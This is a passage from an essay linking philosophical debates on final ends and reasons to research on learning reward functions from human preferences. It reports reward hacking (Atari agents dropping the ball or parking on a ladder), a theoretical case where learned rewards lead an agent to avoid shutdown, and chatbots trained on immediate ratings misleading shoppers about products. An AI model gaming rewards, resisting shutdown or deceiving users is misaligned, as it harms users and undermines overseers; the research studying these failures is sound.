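In later work, Smith tried to derive shared ends from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent is good at finding out about the world and at getting what she wants. Smith argued that she would also want to help other people have these abilities and not to interfere when they use them. If this argument works, every ideal agent shares some ends, which is close to what Korsgaard hoped to establish. An agent has a clear reason to protect her own abilities, including those of her future self. The step to other people's abilities is harder, because Caligula can find his own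 knowledge and freedom useful without having any use for his victims'.

### Whether desires leave any reasons at all

Parfit thought that people who explain reasons by desires or attitudes lose the idea of a reason altogether. In *Normativity*, he retells a story about a young Swiss guest of R. M. Hare's who read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and the guest agreed that people use it to express concern. Since the guest was plainly concerned about several things, Hare told him that he couldn't mean what he had said.

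Parfit didn't think this answered the guest's worry. Everyone agrees that people care about things, and the guest could still wonder whether any of those things really matter. Hare claimed not to understand the difference, and thought that believers in objective values and their opponents were saying the same thing in different words. Parfit replied that the two sides do disagree, since on Hare's view nothing can truly be described as mattering.

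Hare was a non-cognitivist, but in *On What Matters* (2011) Parfit brought a similar charge against desire-based views on which claims about reasons state facts. If "Bill has a reason to put out his cigarette" means only that he would want to put it out if he thought about it carefully and knew the facts, then it is a psychological claim about Bill and does not state that anything counts in favour of putting it out. The charge applies to reasons for taking means as much as to reasons for having ends. If it is sound, someone who denies objective ends on the basis of such a view must also give up normative reasons for means.

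A defender of the reduction can reply that explaining something doesn't get rid of it, just as discovering that water is H₂O didn't show that there is no water. Parfit thought that reasons were too different from psychological facts to be reduced to them, and that a reason could no more be a psychological fact than a river could be a sonnet. A follower of Williams can add that claims about informed deliberation do guide people, because they can show people that they are going wrong by their own standards. The person about to drink petrol, for example, would be glad of the correction. But such claims can only correct people whose deliberation is incomplete. If Bill knows everything relevant, has thought it through, and still wants to smoke, then on this theory there is nothing he could be wrong about.

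A defender of the view can also avoid the charge by giving up the reduction and treating it as a truth about reasons, not a definition, that people have reason to do what would satisfy their informed desires. The view then clearly includes normative reasons. But this principle applies to everyone, whatever they want. As with Hampton's argument about the instrumental norm, the defender therefore has to explain why it couldn't also be true that everyone has reason to avoid agony, whatever they want.

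### The price of each view

Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from the values they already have. On her view, if Caligula's values are coherent and he values torture above all, he has reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so. Many people would reject a theory of reasons rather than accept this conclusion.

Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, tries to limit such problems. He argues that the complaint that desire-based views allow too many reasons, or too few, depends on a further assumption he calls Proportionalism, which is roughly that a reason weighs more when the desire behind it is stronger and when the action serves that desire better. A Humean who rejects Proportionalism can say that Caligula's reason to torture weighs very little, however much he enjoys it, and that a faint concern for someone else could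 give him a weighty reason to stop. She then needs another account of what makes reasons weighty, one that doesn't rely on what is worth wanting.

A realist must accept that people can have reasons they could never discover by thinking, however well informed and coherent they become. She must also explain how she knows what these reasons are. Her best evidence is our confidence that agony is bad whatever day it falls on. But we would probably have that confidence even if realism were false, since animals that ignored pain would not have survived for long. If she relies on it, she must say why it is better evidence than our equally natural tendency to worry less about pains further in the future, which Parfit thought mistaken.

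The two views may make little difference to how anyone treats Caligula. Someone who agrees with Street can hate what Caligula does and try to stop him, just as a realist would. The realist could also tell Caligula that he is making a mistake, but if he is as coherent as the example supposes, that won't change his mind.

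## How training on human feedback mixes means with ends

Anyone trying to help a person needs to know her final ends, whether or not reason can find fault with them. A cook deciding what to serve Alice, for example, needs to know whether she eats vegetables for her health or for the taste.

Developers of AI systems face the cook's problem when they train a system to do what people want. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. A *reward function* scores how good each state is in itself, so it represents final ends. A *value function* estimates the total reward to expect from a state onwards, so it also counts what the state leads to. People supply the reward function, and the agent learns how to collect as much reward as it can. This fits the asymmetry thesis, since people's attitudes settle the ends and the means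 can then be calculated. But it works only if the reward function contains people's ends and nothing else.

### Learning a reward function from choices

It is hard to write a reward function by hand for a task like scrambling an egg, because someone would have to define success in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the function from people's choices instead. Their procedure has three steps:

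1. The agent acts in a video game or a simulated world, and the developers take pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A rater who has read a short description of the task says which clip in each pair is better. She can also call them equally good or say that she can't compare them.
3. A program looks for the reward function that best explains the raters' choices, and the agent trains on that function.

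The steps run at the same time, so raters see new behaviour as the agent changes. They usually answered in three to five seconds, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers later used it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

To explain choices by rewards, the program needs a formula that connects the two. Let *R*(*A*) be the sum of the rewards the agent receives during clip *A*. Then

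P(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = exp *R*(*A*) / [exp *R*(*A*) + exp *R*(*B*)].

If the two clips have equal totals, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If *A*'s total is higher by 1, she chooses *A* about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea to turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. The program adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

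The sums include only rewards received during the clips, so the formula assumes that a rater's choice doesn't depend on what she expects to happen after a clip ends.

### Raters who look ahead

People rarely choose in this way. Someone comparing two cars considers how well each will age, and someone watching a short clip considers what is likely to happen next. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) describe a task in which every step costs one point until the agent reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps along the best route, and another shows two steps that leave the agent further from the goal than when it started. Both clips total −2, so the formula implies that raters will choose each half the time, but most people would choose the first.

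The program doesn't know that raters are looking ahead. If they keep choosing clips in which the agent gets closer to the goal, it can explain their choices only by supposing that being close to the goal is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. On their definition, a learned reward function *r̂* conflates the true reward *r* with the value *V* if there are a positive number *c*, a number *k*, and a number β above 0 and no greater than 1, such that

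*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*.

The numbers *c* and *k* allow for differences of scale and starting point, which don't change what behaviour scores best. The number β is the degree of conflation. If β is 1, the program has learned the value function instead of the reward function.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard procedure can produce complete conflation. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, and raters choose by the reward inside the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. The shared starting state cancels out, so the choices depend only on the difference in *value* between the two end states. The program treats the choices as depending on the difference in *reward* between those states, so it sets the reward difference equal to the value difference. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, and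 their number is unlimited, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant.

None of these raters makes the mistake Moore complained of, which is assuming that whatever is necessary is good in itself. If asked, they would all deny that being close to the goal is good in itself, but the procedure doesn't include that question.

### A valley, a hut and a summit

Giving an agent credit for progress can do a lot of harm, even though one might expect it to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three states, which can be pictured as a valley, a hut and a summit. Each visit lasts a day. The valley is worth 0, a cold day in the hut is worth −1, and the summit is worth *M*, which we can set at 20. The agent can leave the valley only in good weather, which comes on one day in a hundred. From the hut it can go on to the summit or stay where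 it is, and from the summit it always returns to the valley.

The best plan is to climb whenever possible. A full cycle then averages 102 days, 100 of them in the valley, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a day. Staying in the hut earns −1 a day, the worst possible result.

Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the hut a reward of 1. Under this function, climbing earns 21 in 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while staying in the hut earns 1 a day. An agent that maximises the learned reward will go to the hut and never leave, although its true average reward there is −1 a day.

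| Reward function | Valley | Hut | Summit | Daily average from climbing | Daily average from staying in the hut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| Hut credited with 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Value function | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

The last row gives the function the program would learn under the conditions of the theorem, with the valley set at 0. The hut scores nearly as high as the summit because an agent in the hut has already got through the long wait. With this function, the agent would stay in the hut for any summit reward above about 1.01. The climb is worth making only if the summit is worth more than 1, so the agent makes the wrong choice in nearly every case where it should climb.

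Much weaker conflation is also enough. With these numbers, the agent stays in the hut if β is above about 0.06, the point at which the learned function is 94% true reward and 6% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, will keep the agent in the hut if the summit is valuable enough and good weather rare enough. If good weather came as often as one day in fifteen, a credit of 1 for the hut would be too small to keep the agent there, since it would need to be more than 1.25.

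The raters in this example judge the means correctly. The hut is on the way to the summit, and they value it exactly as much as they should. They are also more likely to choose a clip of the agent going on to the summit than one of it staying in the hut, and the learned function likewise scores the summit higher. But the function rewards the agent again for every day in the hut, which is a mistake because the raters valued the hut for a climb that can happen only once per visit.

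According to Marklund and colleagues, confusing means with ends is dangerous in this example because the state that matters most can't be visited often, while the agent can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only as a means. They apply the point to shutdown. If people want an agent to switch itself off, steps towards switching off are valuable as means, and a function that rewards those steps may give the agent a reason to stay on and keep taking them. The agent would then avoid shutdown because it gets credit for approaching it, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will avoid shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

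It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and its authors think their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in realistic settings. Longer clips also contain more actual reward, so the program learns some mixture of reward and value rather than value alone.

### Early evidence from video games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games using learned reward functions, and hid the real scores from the agents. To test the learned functions, they took some from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the new agents did much worse, and their real scores collapsed while their learned reward rose.

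One of the three was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues say that the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there, collecting learned reward indefinitely. The ladder case looks just like the hut case.

But this case doesn't show what happens when raters look ahead, because the frozen functions apparently came from runs in which a program, which couldn't look ahead, compared clips by adding up the game score inside each one. Ibarz and colleagues trace the problem to timing. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and over such short intervals the learned functions matched the score only roughly. A state just before a reward can then get some of the credit because it tends to appear in the same clips as the reward. The state is still credited for what it leads to, but not because a rater looked ahead.

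The study's human raters are better evidence. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, and the two usually go together. But the agents could sometimes get more of the learned reward by letting the ball drop, because they could then make an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalize dying, and the agent became passive. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues had hoped this would encourage exploration, but it produced what they call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

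Some of the poor performance had other causes. Raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In Beamrider, agents did better with human raters than with the program, probably because credit for progress helped. The agents kept exploiting a learned function only when it was frozen. If raters went on comparing clips during training, they could mark down a useless behaviour once it became common. The agents were simple by present standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the agent that drops the ball in order to hit it again is still one of the clearest real examples of a means replacing its end.

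### Credit that the agent has to give back

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may never reach it, so developers often deliberately reward progress towards the goal, which they call shaping. But when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent in 1998 for steering a simulated bicycle closer to its goal, the agent learned to circle the goal, collecting reward each time it came nearer.

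Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the agent's reward the potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. (If later rewards count for less, the developer has to discount the new state's potential in the same way.) The additions and subtractions cancel on any route that returns to its starting point, so the agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles.

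Suppose the hut has a potential of 2 and the valley and summit have potentials of 0. The agent gets an extra 2 when it reaches the hut and loses 2 when it goes on to the summit. If it stays in the hut, it gets 2 − 2 = 0 extra each day, so staying still earns −1 a day. Climbing still earns 0.19, so the best plan is unchanged, but the extra 2 at the hut gives the agent an early sign of progress.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse plan look best in some environments. So keeping credit for progress small isn't enough to make it safe without knowing more about the environment.

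The learned function that traps the agent in the hut rewards it for being there, whereas a potential rewards it for arriving and penalizes it for leaving. A function that gives each state a single number can't do this, because the number doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state or what it does next. The reward functions in the Atari study had this limitation because their only input was the game screen.

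### Advantage mistaken for reward

Knox and colleagues think raters judge clips by how good the agent's decisions are. They measure this by advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the best action available in that state, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Earlier work by Knox's group found that this model fits people's choices better than one based on the reward inside the clip.

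If raters choose in this way and the program uses the standard formula, the program learns the advantage of each action and treats that advantage as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this leaves the best plan unchanged if the program learns the advantages exactly. In the climbing example, going on from the hut has an advantage of 0. Staying there has an advantage of about −1.19, because the agent suffers a cold day and loses the 0.19 it could have averaged by climbing. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will go on to the summit. Using advantages as rewards is a case of potential-based shaping, with each state's value as its potential.

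The difference from the earlier result depends more on whether the learned function scores the state the agent is in or what the agent does there than on what raters have in mind. If two clips begin in the same state and the outcome of every action is certain, a rater who judges by where each clip leads will make the same choices as one who judges by the quality of the decisions. The same judgements about means can therefore be disastrous in one function and harmless in another.

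In practice, the program learns the advantages only approximately. Adding the same number to every advantage doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so choices between such clips can't show that the best action should score exactly 0. This doesn't matter in a task that never ends, but when a task can end, an agent that gets a little reward at every step will put off finishing, and one that loses a little at every step will hurry to finish even when it shouldn't.

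Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small simulated grids, with a program making the choices. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took whichever action had the highest advantage. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. Knox and colleagues had predicted which would do better based on whether the agent could gain reward by going round in a loop, and they were right in 73 of the 75. Including clips that continue after the task is over, when nothing more can be gained or lost, brought the best action's score closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

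They conclude that the mistake is less harmful than expected, which may be why the standard method has worked so well. They still warn against relying on it, because errors in the learned function can arbitrarily bias an agent towards or against ending its task.

### Chatbots and the consequences of a reply

When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, raters usually compare whole replies. Knox and colleagues point out that the training then treats each reply as a complete task. The chatbot learns to give the reply that would score highest now, without trying to set up high scores later in the conversation.

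This removes the danger of the hut. An agent stays in the hut because it is rewarded again each day, but a chatbot trained this way has no later rewards to wait for. If a rater correctly predicts what a reply will lead to and prefers it for that reason, the chatbot should give that reply. Treating the value of a reply as its reward does no harm when the only decision is which reply to give.

The danger returns if developers train a system on the sum of the same scores over many turns. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may feel compelled to wash their hands repeatedly. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for, say, a minute, and then for longer and longer. Raters would rightly approve of a transcript in which a patient holds out for a minute. But a cured patient stops coming, so a system rewarded for each success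 might keep patients on one-minute exercises indefinitely. A responsible company would correct this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step. This hypothetical case has both features that made the hut a trap.

Even when each reply counts as a complete task, raters have to judge it before they know its consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that training still relies on these early judgements, which can mislead when the results come later or depend on circumstances the rater learns about only by following the advice. For example, a reply about investing or medical treatment may look excellent for months before it turns out to be bad advice.

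Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask a chatbot which of three products meet it. The researchers scored the outcome −1 if the customer bought a product that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest product that met it. More expensive products that met the requirement scored less than 1.

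They trained small language models on ratings given straight after the conversation, with a larger language model playing both customer and rater. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. They then trained other models on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Finally, 200 people used one of the two kinds of chatbot and rated it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

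| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People initially rated the two chatbots about equally, so those ratings gave almost no sign of which one was misleading them. Liang and colleagues explain that a rater's score depends on what she predicts will happen, which the chatbot can influence. Training on such scores therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. A simulated outcome helps, even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot's reply can't change it.

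This fault differs from conflation. The shoppers were wrong about means, because they thought a certain television would give them 8K resolution when it wouldn't. The people who rated the climbing agent were right about means, but the program misinterpreted their ratings. The shopping experiment could measure mistakes about means clearly because the researchers gave each person a requirement, which left no doubt about the end.

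Waiting for the outcome before rating corrects a false prediction, but it doesn't separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. For example, a rater who had watched the agent reach the summit would still give the hut a high score.

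## Methods for recovering final ends from human choices

To learn that the hut is only a means, a program has to work out from the same choices both what raters want and how they go about getting it. The choices alone don't settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it includes the person's skill in choosing means and all her biases. Suppose a program has watched Alice for years and has always seen her eat her vegetables. At least two pairs fit:

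- Alice wants to be healthy, and does whatever serves her wants best.
- Alice wants to be ill, and does whatever serves her wants worst.

These pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching Alice for longer wouldn't help. Asking her wouldn't help either, because an Alice who did everything backwards would also answer backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who wants to help Alice but assumes nothing about her planner has no safe option, because whatever he does, under some reward function that fits her behaviour he will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

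Nobody would take the second description of Alice seriously, but Bill's smoking raises the same problem in a realistic form. He may value smoking above seeing his grandchildren grow up and be choosing sensibly, or he may care more about seeing them grow up but keep giving in to a craving.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Replacing "healthy" with "ill" and "best" with "worst" adds almost nothing to the length, so the two descriptions of Alice are about equally simple. Another very simple description is that Alice wants to do exactly what she does, and always does what she wants. It is useless to anyone trying to help her, because it implies that she never makes a mistake.

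A realistic description would be longer, since it would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, with examples but no proof. Their claim about the reversed pair is firmer, because it requires only a computer language in which reversing something is easy.

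They conclude that a program needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how sensibly they choose, and that it can't get these "normative assumptions" from observation. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The methods below all assume that raters tend to choose the clip that is better by their own standards, which rules out the reversed Alice. The methods differ over what makes a clip better.

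### Judging clips by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, assume that raters compare clips by how far the agent departs from the best course of action. They call this departure *regret*, which equals the clip's total advantage with the sign reversed.

One example used to illustrate the regret model compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The second clip contains less reward because of the scrape, but most people would choose it, as the model predicts.

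The input is the usual set of choices between clips. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a trial reward function and estimates the best plan under that function.
2. It adds up how far the actions in each clip fall short of the best ones available.
3. It calculates how probable the raters' choices are if they tend to prefer clips with less regret, and adjusts the reward function to make those choices more probable.

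Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, the program will find a reward function that has exactly the same best plans as the true one. This is because clips with no regret rank highest, and they contain only the best actions. Choices based on the reward inside each clip can reveal less. For example, if all the clips are the same length, these choices can't show whether each step earns or loses a point.

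People can have the same best plans but different final ends. Suppose Alice eats vegetables for her health, and the only alternative is ordinary ice cream. One reward function gives a point for eating vegetables, and another for being healthy. Under both, vegetables are the right choice and ice cream has a regret of one point, so comparing the two foods can't distinguish the functions. Under the theorem, either function is a correct answer. They would rank the options differently only if someone invented an ice cream that was just as healthy, which is when Alice would most need an assistant to know which function is true of her.

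The model also assumes that raters know the best course of action. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what can happen when they don't. A rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. She prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, because she believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure. In fact the edge is a wall. A program that takes the wall into account, and assumes that she did too, can explain her choice only by treating being on the left as one of her final ends, when she was actually mistaken about the means of reaching the treasure.

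The best evidence for the regret model doesn't test this assumption. Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips from a delivery game, in which a vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted their choices better than the reward inside the clips did, and the reward functions inferred using the regret model led to better driving. But the researchers had trained the participants on the game beforehand, so the participants had little reason to be wrong about how it worked.

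### Fitting rewards and forecasts together

Marklund and Van Roy allow raters to be wrong. They suppose that a rater scores a clip by adding the rewards in it to her own forecast of what will follow:

score = *r*(first step) + … + *r*(last step) + *V*(final state).

Here *r* is her reward function and *V* is the total future reward she expects from the state where the clip ends. The forecast *V* doesn't have to be accurate. The program looks for the *r* and *V* that together best explain her choices, then keeps *r* and discards *V*.

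Two axioms support this procedure. The first is that some reward function captures the rater's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones, so that she prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward in the long run. The second is that she has some picture of how events unfold, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the whole future that begins with it and continues according to that picture. The picture can be false, but it must be one where the starting point makes no long-run difference to how much time the agent spends in each state. This excludes a rater who thinks that one wrong turn could trap the agent for good, while a right turn would keep it free.

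Marklund and Van Roy prove that if both axioms hold, some pair of a reward function and a forecast matches all the rater's preferences between clips. They also prove that the reward function in any such pair correctly captures her preferences between complete futures, so it doesn't matter which pair the program finds. The reversed Alice can't satisfy the second axiom, because she would choose the clip whose future she likes less.

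Comparing clips that end in the same place can separate two quantities that a rater has added together, the value of the day shown and her forecast of what will follow. Suppose a rater sees two one-day clips. In one, the agent spends the day in the valley and arrives at the hut. In the other, it spends the day in the hut and stays there. Both clips end in the hut, so her forecast is the same for both and cancels out. The clips then differ only in the value of the day itself, which is 0 in the valley and −1 in the hut. The rater will therefore tend to choose the first clip, however highly she rates the hut as a starting point.

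Comparisons between single steps from the same state, which caused complete conflation in the standard method, are also useful here. A program that fits both forecasts and rewards can learn the forecasts from these comparisons and the rewards from others.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid. They simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, which was worth 1 point per step, with 0 everywhere else. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she rated all the corners highly. Each judged pairs of short random walks, and their different beliefs led to different choices. The program recovered the same reward function from each set of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for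 the worst state to 1 for the best.

The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs that ended in the same square. When they used only pairs that did, the program learned faster, especially if the forecasts were large compared with the rewards. Such pairs are easy to arrange on a grid but would be much harder to arrange with conversations, because two conversations that end with the same words can leave the user believing different things.

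Raters in the early video game experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 15,000 comparisons would take between 12 and 21 hours, for a world with 25 squares. A program that could generalise from one square to similar ones should need fewer. An error of 0.1 can also be too large. In the climbing example, where rewards run from −1 to 20, that is about two points, and overstating the hut's reward by 1.2 points is enough to keep the agent there forever. More comparisons would reduce the error, but Marklund and colleagues accept that perfect separation may be too difficult.

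The simulated people chose exactly as the formula assumes, so the test doesn't show that real people choose this way. Marklund and Van Roy therefore also worked out what happens when the program's assumption is wrong. The table shows whether a program with an accurate model of the world is guaranteed, given unlimited data, to find a reward function that fits what the rater wants.

| What the rater judges by | Program assumes reward inside the clip | Program assumes regret | Program assumes reward plus forecast |
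|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus forecast | No | No | Yes |

Fitting a forecast is never worse than the alternatives in this table. If the rater doesn't look ahead, the program can set all the forecasts to 0. But no method works for a rater who judges by regret and has false beliefs about the world. Her preference for moving left towards the imaginary exit is then partly about the move itself, so the program can't attribute all of it to the forecast.

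The delivery game doesn't show which row real people belong in. Judging by regret leads to the same choice as judging by reward plus forecast when two clips start in the same place, nothing is left to chance, and the rater knows the rules. Real raters may not fit any row exactly. Marklund and Van Roy mention that a rater might learn how the world works from the clips. Her forecast would then depend on everything she had seen, not just on the final state, so the forecasts for two clips that end in the same place might no longer cancel out.

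### Teaching raters to judge as the program assumes

A developer could instead keep a simple formula and get raters to judge the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a version of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants how many points everything was worth, then tried to steer some towards judging by the reward inside each clip and others towards judging by regret. They compared both groups with participants they had not tried to influence.

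| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards reward inside the clip? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

The first method can't work outside an experiment, because a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need to learn it. The second is more practical, but the third row suggests that it has limits. People who had learned to calculate regret in the delivery game no longer followed it more closely than the control group when they judged a spaceship game. They reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned the simpler calculation. The control group was also already fairly close to judging by regret,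 which left less room for improvement.

Changing the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would pay attention to where the vehicle ended up. Instead, their answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

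Choices that fit the program's assumption more closely usually produced better reward functions, but not always. People who had learned to add up the reward in each clip did so, but the program still learned poorly from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation is that such choices can't show whether each step gains or loses points. Most groups had nine or ten people, so a few individuals could also have affected the results.

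Of the questions used in these experiments, the one about immediate outcomes came closest to asking people to ignore means and judge only what is good in itself. The participants could do this because they had a list of points. A rater without one has to separate her own ends from her means, and may not have done so before. Someone who has always praised thrift, for example, may not know whether she values it for its own sake. Raters whom Ibarz and colleagues told to judge only the visible outcome still rewarded hitting the ball.

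Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for language models that carry out long tasks. Most language model training compares single replies, for which the different ways of judging mostly give the same result. The researchers also suspect that people would find it hard to add up the reward within a conversation, and that changing the question people are asked may be more practical there than teaching them a formula.

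### Showing raters what happens next

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues did involve language models. Their method, hindsight simulation, gives the rater a simulated outcome in place of her own forecast. This extends the clip in the formula above, so the clip includes more of what matters and less depends on *V*.

Liang and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks rapidly as the simulation gets longer, if later rewards count for less. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the previous day's. With no simulation, as much as 9 points of the total may be hidden from the rater. Simulating 20 days reduces that maximum to about 1.1 points, and simulating 50 days reduces it to about 0.05.

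To test how much the simulator's accuracy matters, Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons, using either a model ten times as large or the chatbot's own model as the simulator. On the scale where −1 means buying a product that fails the customer's requirement, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored −0.71. The large simulator raised this to 0.18 and the small one to 0.12, so a poor simulation produced most of the improvement.

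The method also worked for recommending restaurants and online courses. Training on shopping alone had some effect on other tasks. On tests of whether a model makes things up, an untrained model averaged 0.44, one trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and one trained with hindsight averaged 0.50. Liang and colleagues warn that simulating one simple outcome may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

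Hindsight simulation still treats the end as given. The simulator checks whether a television has the resolution the customer asked for. If she wanted that resolution only because she thought it would make old films look better, the simulation would have to continue until she watched one to check whether she was right.

### What a recovered reward function describes

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is, with the person's reward function as what ought to be. The comparison is a little misleading, because what Alice values for its own sake is a fact about her mind, even if it is hard to infer from her behaviour. None of these methods attempts the further step from "Alice values health" to "health is worth valuing".

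Armstrong and Mindermann's phrase "normative assumptions" fits judgements about means better than judgements about final ends. To decide that Bill's cigarette was a lapse and not what he most wanted, a program needs some view of what choosing well involves. Someone who doubts that there are facts about rationality can treat that view as a hypothesis about how Bill's mind works, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, his behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

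If one of these methods worked perfectly on Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, it would produce a reward function that gives no weight to that pain. This would be the right result, because it matches what he wants. Parfit and Street could both accept it and still disagree about whether he is making a mistake.

The grid experiment doesn't favour Street, though it may seem to. A program can compare the second person's forecasts with the grid, where robots don't pass through walls, but it has nothing to compare the goal with. This would be true even if some goals were objectively better than others, because the researchers defined success as recovering what the two people wanted. A believer in objective ends could run the same program, accept the same reward function, and still ask whether there is any good reason for a robot to be in the top right corner.

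## Telling raters' mistakes about means from their differences over ends

Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit a single reward function to all of them. Raters often disagree, and the asymmetry thesis affects how a developer should respond. If judgements about means are objective, then when two raters disagree about what a treatment will do, at least one of them is wrong, and evidence may correct the mistake. If judgements about final ends are not objective, raters who want different things need not be mistaken. A developer who averages their preferences is then choosing whose ends count rather than estimating a right answer.

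### Doubters and music lovers

Suppose someone with a chronic illness asks a chatbot for advice. One reply recommends a treatment that cures most patients but slightly dulls their hearing, and another recommends waiting. A developer asks two groups of 100 raters which reply they would prefer if they were the patient.

Two groups of 100 raters can each split 60 to 40 in favour of a treatment for different reasons. In one, everyone puts health first, but 40 raters wrongly believe that the treatment fails. In the other, everyone knows that it works, but 40 care more about music than about health. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60% share into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the program learns the same thing from both groups.

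In Stevenson's terms, the doubters disagree with the majority in belief, and the music lovers disagree in attitude. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only confirm the 60%. But suppose the developer shows everyone a well-run trial of the treatment, and 30 of the 40 doubters change their minds.

| The 40 dissenters | Vote before the trial | Fitted difference | Vote after the trial | Fitted difference |
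|---|---|---|---|---|
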